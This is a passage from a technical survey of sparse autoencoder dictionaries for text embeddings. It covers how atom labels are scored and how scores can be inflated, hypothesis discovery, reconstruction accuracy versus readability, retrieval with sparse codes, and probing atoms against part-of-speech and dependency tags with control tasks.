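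They tested a dictionary of about a million atoms for token vectors of Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 atoms with an ordinary label score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the new examples, and 23 of these were at 0.2 or below. An atom can therefore have an excellent label score and still miss most new examples, though this was uncommon.

To check whether the generated passages were poor imitations, human annotators compared 62 that had failed to activate an atom with the atom's real examples. They rated 79% of these passages indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the atom.

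Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 atoms and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. One possible cause is absorption, where a broad atom stops firing on texts that activate a narrower one. For example, an atom for mathematics might not fire on texts about algebra. The label "mathematics" would then cause false alarms on those texts, even though it correctly describes the texts that do activate the atom.

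These figures may be too optimistic. Tian and colleagues excluded rare atoms and atoms that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples, which removed 79% of atoms in the largest dictionaries. Most of the 15 examples were also among the atom's strongest activations. The method would be easy to use on sentence embeddings, where the examples are already complete texts. Sensitivity there could also be low because a Top-k encoder leaves an atom out whenever k others score higher, even if the text has the property.

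### Scores that don't depend on the label

A judge can score well on some tests without reading the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found this in data from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores atoms of language models with their labels and test results. In the test, called fuzzing, a judge sees short passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. In active passages, the software marks the tokens where the atom fires at 30% or more of the passage's maximum. Inactive passages have no such tokens, so the software marks a fixed number at random. That number is the average count of active tokens in the active passages, rounded up. Because the count includes active tokens below the 30% threshold, inactive passages get more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

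Chen scored a rule that only counts the marks in each passage. The rule uses the number of marks in the inactive passages and answers "yes" whenever a passage has a different number. On 1,001 stored test runs for 500 atoms of GPT-2, its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the labels. A version that estimates the number from the unlabelled passages reached 0.902 on 500 other atoms, where the language models reached 0.844. Another rule answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, because the website cuts most passages so that the strongest activation is in the middle. This rule reached 0.979.

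A judge who reads whole sentences without marks has neither cue, because there are no marks to count and an atom has a single weight for the entire sentence, so there is no peak to put in the middle. The order of the texts can still reveal the answer if the judge sees several at once and the active ones come first. O'Neill and colleagues avoid this by showing the Predictor one abstract at a time. Active and inactive texts might also differ in length or source if the researcher selects them in different ways. Chen's rules ignore the text, so they would not detect this. Repeating the test with labels swapped between atoms is a simple check for all such cues. In one of Chen's tests, built to avoid the position cue, the average correlation fell from 0.331 with the right labels to 0.013 with shuffled ones.

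The finding undermines absolute scores, but it does not show that published rankings of atoms or dictionaries are wrong. A balanced accuracy of 0.84 is not good evidence for a label when a rule that ignores the label gets 0.97. Autoencoders with random directions can also score close to trained ones, according to work that Chen cites. When Chen gave active and inactive passages matching marks, the counting rule dropped to chance, but the two language models tested this way did about as well as before, so they had apparently not been counting marks. The score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by 0.001, and that of Gemma 3 27B rose by 0.028. A planned test for distorted rankings found none, but it also failed to detect a cue that Chen had planted.

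### Finding hypotheses with labelled atoms

Labels can also be tested by whether they predict an outcome, such as which of two headlines for the same article gets more clicks. Movva and colleagues train a Top-k autoencoder on the embeddings of the texts, select 20 atoms whose weights best predict the outcome, and have GPT-4o label them. Each label is then a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more clicks. To test it, another model reads new texts and marks which ones fit the label.

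The method depends on the label predicting the outcome about as well as the atom does. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Movva and colleagues prove that

|S(label) − S(atom)| ≤ (1 − min(hit rate, precision)) / min(P(label does not fit), P(atom inactive))

A label with a high hit rate and high precision must therefore be almost as predictive as its atom. At the 0.9% precision calculated earlier, however, the right-hand side is about 1.1, and since S can't exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing. Movva and colleagues score labels by F1 on 100 strongly and 100 weakly activating texts, which doesn't measure this precision.

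The score is still a useful guide for choosing between labels. The researchers generated ten labels for each of 20 atoms from a dictionary of restaurant reviews. The best-scoring labels together explained 76% of the variation in star ratings, and the worst-scoring ones explained 61%. Scoring made little difference on speeches from the US Congress, where 15 of 20 hypotheses held up on new speeches with the scoring step and 14 without it.

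Across headlines, reviews and speeches, 45 of 60 hypotheses were statistically significant on new texts, compared with 20 to 24 for three other methods. Some of these hypotheses added to earlier research on the same data. In the speeches, 28 of the 33 significant hypotheses still predicted the speaker's party after accounting for a published list of 300 partisan phrases.

Because the final test doesn't involve the atom, a label that misdescribes its atom but happens to predict clicks would pass. These successes therefore support the hypotheses more than the labels. A label can also seem correct but select different articles from the ones it should. In a test with known answers, the method was supposed to recover a category of Wikipedia articles on Atlantic tropical cyclones, and it produced the label "is about hurricanes or tropical storms". A language model judged the two descriptions to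 be the same, but the articles they selected matched with an F1 of only 0.52, perhaps because the label also fits storms in other oceans.

A label may also be predictive only because it tracks something else, such as the topic of a text. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this by letting researchers account for chosen variables when they select atoms. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines generating many hypotheses with formal statistical tests of them.

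*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* presents a broader toolkit for data analysis, with atoms learned from token vectors. The toolkit runs each document through Llama 3.3 70B and records the highest weight that each of about 61,500 labelled atoms reaches on any token. This gives a searchable list of the document's properties, but it doesn't decompose a sentence embedding, because it takes the maximum. The toolkit can also compare how often each atom occurs in two collections, or find pairs of atoms that occur together unexpectedly often.

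To compare the answers of different chatbots, the toolkit rewrites the stored labels of the 200 atoms that differ most between them, condenses these labels into at most ten hypotheses, and has a language model check each hypothesis against every answer. One result was that Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in questions 20 percentage points more often than other leading models of the time. It cost two to eight times as much to have a language model propose the differences directly.

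An imprecise label can still lead to the right examples. In training data for the chatbot Tulu-3, the toolkit found that atoms for mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the questions often occurred together with an atom for "hope" in the answers. "Hope" is a poor summary of this pattern, but reading the examples revealed many answers to maths problems that contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". New test questions showed that Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase and sometimes repeated it in answers about programming.

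Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are best at helping to discover concepts that nobody had thought to look for. Simpler methods often work better for concepts known in advance. They cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, in which classifiers that used atom weights did no better than those that used the original vectors. A researcher who already knows the concept can train a probe for it instead of looking for an atom with a matching label.

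## How much of the vector is kept, and at what cost to readability

Even with good labels, a person has to read one label for every active atom. A code with 16 active atoms is much quicker to read than one with 128. But shorter codes rebuild the vector less accurately, so anyone who trains a dictionary has to decide how much of the embedding to give up for readability.

### An early test on whole sentences

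Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, measured both sides of this trade-off a year before Sentence-BERT. They trained a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, to compress each sentence into one vector and then regenerate the sentence from it. They compared a dense version with 500 coordinates to three sparse ones:

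- k-SVD leaves the dense network unchanged and learns 2,000 atoms from its vectors, with 15 to 100 active per sentence.
- k-Sparse puts a Top-k step in the middle of the network, so the network learns to regenerate sentences from only k non-zero coordinates.
- Sparsemax replaces the Top-k step with a function whose outputs add up to 1 and are often exactly zero, so the number of active coordinates can vary.

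To score readability without human judges, they adapted a coherence measure from topic models. For each atom (or coordinate), they took the n = 10 sentences with the highest weights, removed stop words (very common words such as "the" and "is"), and averaged the similarity of all 45 pairs:

coh = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ sim(xₚ, x_q), summed over all pairs p < q

A model's score is the average over its atoms. Trifonov and colleagues used three versions of the similarity. Jaccard similarity is the number of words two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Bag-of-words similarity is the cosine between their word counts. The third is the negative of the Word Mover's Distance, which measures how far the words of one sentence would have to move, in a space of word vectors, to match those of the other. Without stop words, "A cat lying on a suitcase" and "a man lying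 on a beach" have three words each and share one, so their Jaccard similarity is 1/5 and their bag-of-words similarity is 1/3. Only the third measure is higher when two sentences use different but related words, such as "cat" and "kitten".

The table shows coherence by the third measure, where values closer to zero are better. Relatedness is the correlation between human ratings of how related two sentences are and the predictions of a small model trained on the vectors or codes.

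| | Coherence, image captions | Coherence, film dialogue | Relatedness, film dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of sentences | −3.12 | −2.06 | |
| Dense | −3.00 | −1.85 | 0.61 |
| k-SVD, 100 active | −3.08 | −1.99 | 0.34 |
| k-SVD, 15 active | −2.86 | −1.88 | 0.33 |
| k-Sparse, 100 active | −3.02 | −2.01 | 0.56 |
| k-Sparse, 15 active | −2.86 | −1.76 | 0.55 |

On captions, both methods with 15 active atoms beat random pairs by more than twice the dense model's margin. With 100 active atoms, they were less coherent than the dense model. Sparsemax did worst on captions, scoring below random pairs.

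The relatedness scores come from the models trained on film dialogue, and in those models k-SVD's drop in relatedness did not come with more coherent atoms. k-SVD lost almost half of the correlation and was still slightly less coherent than the dense model. k-Sparse became more coherent and lost much less accuracy, probably because the network learned to work with sparse vectors from the start. With 15 active coordinates, k-Sparse classified the sentiment of film reviews slightly better than the dense model (62.2% against 60.6%).

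The k-SVD codes were about equally poor at relatedness with 15 and with 100 active atoms. If missing information were the main problem, the longer codes should have done better. A more likely cause is that similar vectors can get quite different codes when atoms overlap. In the earlier example with four atoms, the vector (0, 1, 1) can be written as either √2 a₄ or a₂ + a₃, which have no atom in common.

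When Trifonov and colleagues replaced each atom's top ten sentences with ten random ones that activate it, coherence on captions fell to −3.06 for k-SVD and −3.01 for k-Sparse, not far above random pairs, so most of the gain in readability comes from the sentences that activate an atom most strongly. The coherence measure also misses any pattern made of stop words. One atom's top captions all begin with "there is a", which a reader would notice, but the atom scores −3.47, worse than random pairs. Shin and Kim's atom for "there is" would presumably score poorly for the same reason.

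### Dictionary size and active atoms

There are two ways to rebuild vectors more accurately: adding atoms to the dictionary or allowing more of them to be active. O'Neill and colleagues varied both on their scientific abstracts. Their error measure is 1 minus the explained variance. For a fixed number of active atoms k, the error L followed a power law in the number of atoms n:

L(n) = c n^(−α)

In astronomy, for example, the error was 0.61 n^(−0.12) for k = 16 and 0.46 n^(−0.15) for k = 64. Across both collections, α ranged from 0.12 to 0.18. Doubling the dictionary therefore cuts the error by only 8% to 12%, and halving the error would take roughly 50 to 320 times as many atoms, if the power law holds that far. Doubling k reduces the error more. With 3,072 atoms, the astronomy error fell from 0.226 at k = 16 to 0.182 at k = 32 and 0.111 at k = 128.

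These fits cover only 3,072 to 12,288 atoms, and the errors were measured during training, on abstracts the models had trained on dozens of times. A low training error does not always mean the dictionary is useful. A dictionary with one atom for each of the 272,000 astronomy abstracts could reconstruct every embedding perfectly with one active atom per abstract, but it would only be a list of the abstracts.

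As noted earlier, O'Neill and colleagues' label scores fell as k and n rose, so a larger dictionary may be harder to read even though it does not make each code longer. Park and colleagues isolated the effect of k by keeping the dictionary at 24,576 atoms. In an intruder test with ten passages per atom, a language model's accuracy fell from 85.9% with 32 active atoms to 76.4% with 128, compared with 46% for the embedding's original coordinates. A reader of the longer codes therefore has four times as many atoms to look at, and each is somewhat harder to interpret.

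### What 93% of the variance leaves out

Shin and Kim report some of the highest explained variance for sentence embeddings. With 32 active atoms, it was 0.914 for a dictionary of 4,096 atoms, 0.921 for 8,192 and 0.926 for 12,288.

Such figures mean little unless the calculation subtracts the mean vector. E5, the model Shin and Kim decomposed, gives even unrelated sentences fairly high cosines, so its vectors share a large common component. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine between random texts is the squared length of the mean vector. If this were 0.7, a decoder that gave every sentence the mean vector would account for 70% of the total squared length. Shin and Kim's formula does subtract the mean, so that decoder would score 0, and their 0.926 is the share of the variation between sentences that is kept.

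Still, 0.926 is less accurate than it sounds, because it is a share of squared length. The remaining 0.074 corresponds to a residual with a typical length of

√0.074 ≈ 0.27

or 27% of the length of the centred vector (the embedding minus the mean). If the residual is perpendicular to the rebuilt vector, as it is when the weights fit as well as possible, the angle θ between the original and rebuilt centred vectors is given by

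sin θ ≈ 0.27, so θ ≈ 16°

The same calculation for other dictionaries gives larger errors:

| | Active atoms | Explained variance | Residual length | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and Kim, Wikipedia sentences | 32 | 0.926 | 27% | 16° |
| O'Neill and colleagues, astronomy abstracts | 32 | 0.848 | 39% | 23° |
| O'Neill and colleagues, astronomy abstracts | 128 | 0.906 | 31% | 18° |
| Park and colleagues, web passages | 32 | 0.810 | 44% | 26° |
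| Park and colleagues, web passages | 128 | 0.893 | 33% | 19° |

The first three rows use dictionaries with 12,288 atoms. The embedding models and texts differ, so the table does not show which method is best. For example, single sentences may be easier to rebuild than abstracts and passages.

An error of 16° can change the order of search results. Suppose again that the mean accounts for 0.7 of the squared length of E5's vectors. The part that varies then has a length of √0.3 ≈ 0.55, and 27% of that is about 0.15. In 1,024 dimensions, a residual of this length in a random direction changes the dot product with a query by about

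0.15 / √1024 ≈ 0.005

Shin and Kim list the five best matches for a query about a long-jump record at the Olympic trials. Their cosines range from 0.8483 to 0.8436, a difference of 0.0047. Random errors alone could reorder these five matches, but would rarely lift an unrelated sentence into the list. Real residuals are not random, so the damage could be greater for some queries. If the dictionary has no atom for a rare name, the rebuilt vectors lose much of the information about that name in every sentence, which most affects searches for it.

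### Searching with rebuilt vectors

Park and colleagues tested this effect by rebuilding the embeddings of SimLM, a dense search model, and repeating its searches over 8.8 million web passages. Their main measure, MRR@10, is the average score across searches, where each search scores 1 divided by the rank of the first correct passage, or 0 if none is in the top ten.

The original embeddings scored 0.411. The rebuilt ones scored 0.328 with 32 active atoms and 0.371 with 128, losses of 20% and 10%. With the rebuilt embeddings, the correct passage was among the top 1,000 for 96.4% to 98.0% of queries, compared with 98.6% for the original embeddings. As the calculation above suggests, the errors mostly change the order of passages with similar scores. An overall measure of ranking can hide this. On two other sets of queries, the correlation between the original and rebuilt rankings was 0.93 even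 with 32 active atoms.

How much accuracy is enough depends on what the decomposition is for. Park and colleagues gave people the labels and weights of a passage's active atoms and asked them to pick that passage out of ten. With the 32-atom codes, people chose correctly 94.3% of the time, but the other nine passages were random, so they needed only the gist. To explain why one good result ranks above another, a decomposition must also include the small differences that determined the order. These may be in the part the atoms miss, just as S3BERT's unnamed residual largely determines its similarity scores. Explained variance also doesn't show whether the codes preserve grammatical information, or whether the atoms match features the model uses.

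### Searching with the codes themselves

A search engine can also compare the sparse codes directly, without rebuilding the vectors. It then treats each atom as a word and stores a list of the passages that activate it. A query needs to be compared only with passages that share at least one of its atoms. Park and colleagues score a query q and passage d with a variant of BM25, the keyword formula mentioned earlier:

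score(q, d) = Σ idf(i) × f(q, i) × f(d, i), summed over the atoms i active in both

The factor idf(i) gives rare atoms more weight. The function f reduces the influence of very large weights, and for passages it also corrects for the total weight of the code.

| Active atoms | Rebuilt vectors (MRR@10) | Codes (MRR@10) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.328 | 0.343 |
| 48 | 0.338 | 0.353 |
| 64 | 0.347 | 0.359 |
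| 128 | 0.371 | 0.368 |
| Original embedding | 0.411 | |

The codes score below the original embedding, but the shorter codes score slightly higher than the vectors rebuilt from them. These results depend heavily on the scoring formula. Its settings were chosen on the same queries used to compute the scores, which may inflate the codes' scores a little. With a plain dot product between codes instead, the scores drop to 0.274 for 32 active atoms and 0.316 for 128.

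The codes are less accurate than the original embeddings but take much less space. The whole collection takes 0.57 to 1.27 gigabytes as codes, compared with 26 gigabytes as embeddings. The codes also do much better than keyword BM25, which scored 0.183. For 988 of the 6,980 queries, BM25 didn't find the correct passage in its top 1,000, often because the passage used different words. On these queries, the codes scored 0.124 to 0.143 and the original embeddings scored 0.185.

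*Latent Terms*, by Clavié and colleagues, gets better results with codes from token vectors. It runs the frozen search model, encodes each token vector separately, adds up the codes, takes the square root of each total and applies BM25. The autoencoder learns only to rebuild token vectors of general web text, without examples of queries and relevant documents. The table shows the average quality of the top ten results (nDCG@10, maximum 1) over 15 collections.

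| Search model | Own scoring | Token codes with BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever (one vector per text) | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic (one vector per text) | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| BERT (not trained for search) | | 0.245 |

The codes clearly beat Contriever's own scoring, but the result for Nomic is closer to a tie. Clavié and colleagues tuned BM25 separately for each collection. Without tuning, their results on 14 of the 15 collections average 0.527, compared with 0.530 for Nomic's own scoring.

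These codes differ from Park and colleagues' mainly in bypassing pooling, so they can still contain a name that occurs once in a long passage. The benefit is clearest on LIMIT, a benchmark of simple facts designed to expose the limits of single vectors. Contriever's own scoring retrieved 2.7% of the relevant documents in its top 20, token codes from the same model retrieved 51%, and keyword BM25 retrieved 95%. GTE-ModernColBERT gains nothing on average because its own scoring already compares individual token vectors.

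Besides bypassing pooling, the token codes are much longer than those in Park and colleagues' search index, which stores an average of 23 or 65 atoms per passage. The two teams also had only one test collection in common. On that collection, token codes scored 0.417 against 0.424 for Nomic's own scoring, and 0.366 against 0.359 for Contriever's. They roughly matched the dense models, while Park and colleagues' codes lost at least 10%. Running both kinds of code on the same embedding model would show how much of the difference comes from pooling.

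Token codes also depend heavily on the scoring formula. On five collections, the Nomic codes averaged 0.582 with BM25 and 0.381 with a plain dot product. Clavié and colleagues attribute this to how often the atoms occur. Like words, a few atoms are extremely common and most are rare, which is the pattern BM25 was designed for. Very common atoms are of little use to a reader, but removing them all would hurt the search. Dropping the most common 1% of atoms lowered accuracy on the web passages by 1%, and dropping the top 10% lowered it by 8%.

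The success of *Latent Terms* is good evidence that token vectors contain searchable information in a sparse form. It shows little about how faithfully a code can represent a sentence embedding, because much of the improvement probably comes from information that the sentence embedding lacks.

### Training the codes for search

Codes from whole-text embeddings can also beat the original vectors if the autoencoder learns from examples of relevant documents. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained Top-k autoencoders on medical embeddings with the usual reconstruction loss and a contrastive loss, which moves a query's code closer to the code of a relevant document and further from those of other documents.

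On held-out queries from CURE, the medical collection used for training, the original embeddings from the general-purpose model BGE scored 53.1 (nDCG@10 × 100). The codes scored 57.1 with 64 active atoms and 60.5 with 256. Most of this gain comes from the relevance examples. In a control without sparsity or extra dimensions, training on reconstruction alone scored no better than the original embeddings, and 7.5 points lower than training on both reconstruction and the relevance examples.

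The gain mostly disappeared on other collections. Bouchacourt and Brison tested three embedding models on five medical collections that they had not used for training. Codes with 256 active atoms had a higher average score than the original embeddings in only 3 of these 15 comparisons. BGE's score on one collection, for example, fell from 77.2 to 73.9. Labels written from CURE also became less reliable on other collections. For BGE codes with 64 active atoms, the correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.44 on CURE and 0.23 to 0.33 elsewhere. Results on a dictionary's own collection may therefore overstate how accurate and readable its codes will be in a search engine that has to handle new material.

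Another approach retrains the language model and leaves the dictionary fixed. It builds on SPLADE, a search method that represents each text by weights on the words and word pieces in the model's vocabulary, including related words not in the text. *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Formal, Louis and colleagues, 2026) replaces this vocabulary with a dictionary of about 131,000 atoms, already trained on token vectors of Llama 3.1 8B. The resulting model, SPLARE, compresses large weights with a logarithm, then takes each atom's largest weight over the tokens.

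With at most 40 active atoms per query and 400 per document, SPLARE averaged 62.3 on a multilingual search benchmark, compared with 61.7 for a SPLADE model trained in the same way. *From Tokens to Concepts* (2026) also replaces SPLADE's vocabulary with atoms and reports performance comparable to SPLADE's. The best dense model in Formal and colleagues' comparison scored 70.9, but it was trained on different data.

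SPLARE shows the cost of shorter codes clearly, because the same trained model can use different limits:

| Limit per query / per document | Average search score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.8 |
| 40 / 400 | 62.3 |
| 20 / 200 | 59.9 |
| 10 / 100 | 56.0 |

With ten atoms per query, a person could read them all, but the score drops by nearly eight points. Formal and colleagues took the atoms' labels from Neuronpedia and kept the dictionary fixed, partly to preserve the atoms' meaning. But the labels may no longer fit, because retraining the language model changes the vectors that the dictionary receives, and an atom may now fire on different texts. In one of their examples, a Tamil question about how many Indians died under British rule is matched with a correct document about the British Indian Army. Several of the atoms that contribute most to the match have fitting labels, such as military casualties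 and colonial powers, but the tenth is labelled "references to corporate structure and business dynamics". Scoring the labels again on the retrained model would show whether such mismatches are common.

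## Checking atoms against part of speech and syntactic role

Explained variance measures how much of a vector the atoms keep, but not what kind of information. Grammatical tags can be used to check this because they are assigned independently of the atoms. They give each word's part of speech and its dependency relation to another word. If an atom supposedly represents adjectives, a researcher can list the words that activate it and count how many are tagged as adjectives, without asking a language model to judge the atom's label.

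Tags assigned by software contain errors. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, checked automatic grammatical annotations by hand for 200 sentences in each of five tasks and found that 84% to 88% were right. A network trained to reproduce the parser's output scored 95.1% on a task where only 88% of the parser's answers were right, so it had apparently learned the parser's mistakes too. Tehenan and colleagues took their tags from Stanza, a newer automatic parser, so atoms that agree closely with those tags may also reproduce some of their errors.

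### Probes on the token vectors

Before learning any atoms, Tehenan and colleagues trained linear probes and small two-layer non-linear probes on the token vectors of their three embedding models (all-MiniLM-L6-v2, all-mpnet-base-v2 and multilingual E5). For part of speech on MiniLM, the linear probe reached an accuracy of 0.89 and the non-linear probe reached 0.94. The gaps on the other models were similarly small. For dependency relations, the non-linear probe was modestly more accurate. Two baselines, one with shuffled inputs and one with random predictions, stayed near chance.

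Tehenan and colleagues conclude that the models encode most of this information linearly. That is a fair reading, although the non-linear probe makes only about half as many errors on part of speech (6% against 11%). They also found that the twelfth-strongest direction in the linear probe's weights matched interjections, a rare class. This match is weaker evidence for readable directions in the embeddings, because the probe learned its weights from the tags.

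The baselines rule out chance as the explanation for the probes' success, but the probes may still have succeeded by recognising words. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that identifies the word "table" from its vector can label it a noun without using anything the model has computed about the sentence. Shuffling the inputs removes both this shortcut and the grammar, so it can't distinguish between them.

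### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a baseline that keeps the shortcut and removes the grammar. They give each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the same 45 tags as the real task, and the word keeps this tag wherever it occurs. "Table" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising words and memorising the answers. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

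selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They also built a control for dependency structure, where the probe must find the word that a given word depends on. In the control version, each vocabulary word always points to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The results are for ELMo, an older language model:

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
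|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency structure, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency structure, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The large non-linear probe learns random tags almost as well as real ones, so its high accuracy on real tags is poor evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorises a lot. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes predicted part of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

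Tehenan and colleagues did not run control tasks, so the advantage of their non-linear probe might come from better memorisation. This would not undermine their claim that the encoding is mostly linear, but it is unclear how much of the 0.89 reflects grammar in context.

Researchers still use control tasks, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as an answer to the worry that a probe's accuracy reflects its own capacity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving a word like "love" the same tag everywhere, when in real text it can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy is then to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unknown words, and the task doesn't resemble language. A selectivity of 26 therefore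 has no clear meaning by itself, though selectivity is still useful for comparing probes.

Words that can be more than one part of speech offer a more direct test for atoms. If an atom activates on "love" as a verb but not as a noun, word identity can't explain the difference.

### Ten atoms and their relations

Tehenan and colleagues then compared the atoms of their 64-atom MiniLM dictionary with the tags. They list the ten atoms most closely tied to a single dependency relation:

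| Atom | Most common relation | Share | Top words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | adjectival modifier | 92% | technical, major, cool, Special |
| 3 | part of a name | 81% | Wheeler, Fuller, Barrow, Crosby |
| 49 | root | 80% | rigged, sent, set, carried |
| 21 | noun modifying a noun | 79% | job, characteristic, reference, occupation |
| 5 | numeral modifier | 63% | 400, 1500, 1801, 350 |
| 41 | subject | 61% | they, him, wife, husband |
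| 60 | root | 59% | one, is, One, gave |
| 46 | oblique (such as a time or place) | 58% | 1797, 1899, 1806, 1890 |
| 26 | adverbial modifier | 50% | away, alongside, abroad, tomorrow |
| 17 | adverbial modifier | 50% | openly, simply, undoubtedly, vigorously |

The agreement is less surprising because training used these same tags. But the classifier can combine all the weights in a code, so the loss doesn't require a separate atom for each relation. An atom that is 92% adjectival modifiers is more specialised than the loss requires. The other 54 atoms are at or below about 50%, so most of the dictionary doesn't correspond to single relations.

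The shares are also easier to judge when compared with how common each relation is. Every sentence has one root, so the 20,000 sentences contain about 20,000 roots among 140,000 tokens, or 14%. Atom 60's share of 59% is about four times that rate, and atom 49's share is between five and six times it.

Several atoms could represent a type of word just as well as a syntactic role. Atom 3's top words are surnames, atom 46's are years, and atom 49's are past forms of verbs, which are often the root of a sentence. Atom 41 supposedly represents subjects, but one of its four top words is "him", which is almost never a subject in standard English. All four words refer to people, who are often subjects. The loss term for reconstructing each word's static vector probably encourages such atoms.

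Atom 58 could represent either adjectives or the role of modifying a noun. In "a cool drink", "cool" is an adjectival modifier. In "the drink is cool", it is still an adjective, but under Stanza's annotation scheme it is the root. An atom for adjectives should fire on both, and an atom for the role only on the first. The 92% share isn't enough to tell which one atom 58 represents, because adjectives in running text are so often modifiers.

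Tehenan and colleagues also describe atom 58 inconsistently. In their table, they label it as the atom for adjectival modifiers, and its top words fit that label. But when they discuss contributions to the sentence embedding, they describe it as an atom for adverbs about actions and say that it contributes weakly. That description would suit atom 17, so it isn't clear which atom they mean.

### Precision and coverage

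The 92% is the atom's precision, the proportion of its activations that fall on adjectival modifiers. It doesn't show the atom's coverage, the proportion of all adjectival modifiers that activate it. Suppose the corpus contains 7,000 adjectival modifiers. The same precision is compatible with very different atoms:

| | Narrow atom | Broad atom |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that activate it | 1,000 | 7,000 |
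| Of these, adjectival modifiers | 920 | 6,440 |
| Precision | 92% | 92% |
| Coverage | 13% | 92% |
| F1 | 0.23 | 0.92 |

The narrow atom might fire only on words like "technical" and "major". A reader can be fairly sure that a word is an adjectival modifier when the atom is active, but can infer almost nothing when it is inactive. Coverage is easy to compute once the text is tagged, because the tags identify every adjectival modifier, including those that don't activate the atom. Coverage is harder to measure with free-text labels, because a judge has to read many inactive texts to find the misses.

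### How well whole codes predict the tags

The automated search over training settings does show how much grammar the codes as a whole contain. For MiniLM, Tehenan and colleagues list 30 runs (two of them identical) with 64 or 128 atoms, and report each run's reconstruction error and its F1 for predicting each kind of tag. Seven runs failed or did poorly. In the others, F1 was between 0.74 and 0.87 for part of speech and between 0.28 and 0.44 for dependency relations.

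| MiniLM run | Reconstruction error | Part of speech (F1) | Dependency (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reconstruction error | 0.034 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Best part-of-speech score | 0.080 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Best linear 64-atom run on part of speech | 0.096 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Best linear 64-atom run on dependency | 0.067 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

The dictionary that rebuilds vectors best is therefore not the best for predicting part of speech, although it has the highest dependency score. Which dictionary is "best-performing" depends on which of the three measures matters most. The main analysis uses a linear dictionary with 64 atoms, so its codes predict dependency relations with an F1 of at most 0.42. The maximum dependency scores for the other models were no higher, at 0.37 for MPNet and 0.42 for E5.

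These F1 values are not comparable with the probes' accuracies, because they appear to give every class equal weight. In the failed runs, the part-of-speech F1 was about 0.02, roughly the average over 17 parts of speech for a classifier that always answered "noun", since it would score zero on the other 16. Rare dependency relations would then count as much as subjects and objects, so the codes may do well on common relations and badly on rare ones.

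The failed runs also give a rough scale for the reconstruction error. Four of them, with sparsity penalties at or near the strongest, had errors of about 0.12. If the penalty reduced their codes to almost nothing, 0.12 is roughly the error of rebuilding every token as the same vector. The lowest error for a linear 64-atom dictionary, 0.063, would then mean that the dictionary misses about half of the variation between token vectors, though the atoms in the table may describe the other half well.

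### Grammar in the pooled vector

Nouns, verbs and the root rank high in Tehenan and colleagues' comparison of contributions to the sentence embedding, but the comparison favors frequent categories. Sentences average seven tokens, so the root would get about 14% of the total even if every word contributed equally. Dividing each category's contribution by its share of the words would correct for this. For example, if nouns made up 25% of words and contributed 30% of the total, the average noun would contribute 1.2 times as much as the average word.

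### Atoms without grammatical training

Three further controls would show how much of the agreement between atoms and tags comes from the training labels:

- Train a dictionary of the same size without the two classification terms. Any atoms that still match a relation owe nothing to the tags.
- Train with tags shuffled among the tokens. This shows how high the top shares get when there is nothing to learn.
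- Train with a random but fixed tag for each word, as in a control task. If an atom then reaches a share of 92% for a random tag, such a share is not evidence of grammar.

The closest evidence on the first point comes from work on ordinary sparse autoencoders. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) trains a separate probe for each part of speech on the atom weights. Each probe relies on a limited group of atoms, but no part of speech corresponds to a single atom. The groups are larger for open classes, such as nouns and verbs, than for closed ones, such as determiners.

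Grammatical information therefore appears in atoms without grammatical labels, but it is spread over several of them. The one-to-one matches in Tehenan and colleagues' table may come partly from the labels. They may also come from the dictionary's small size, because 64 atoms leave little room to split nouns into narrower kinds. Separating these explanations would require an unlabelled dictionary of the same size.

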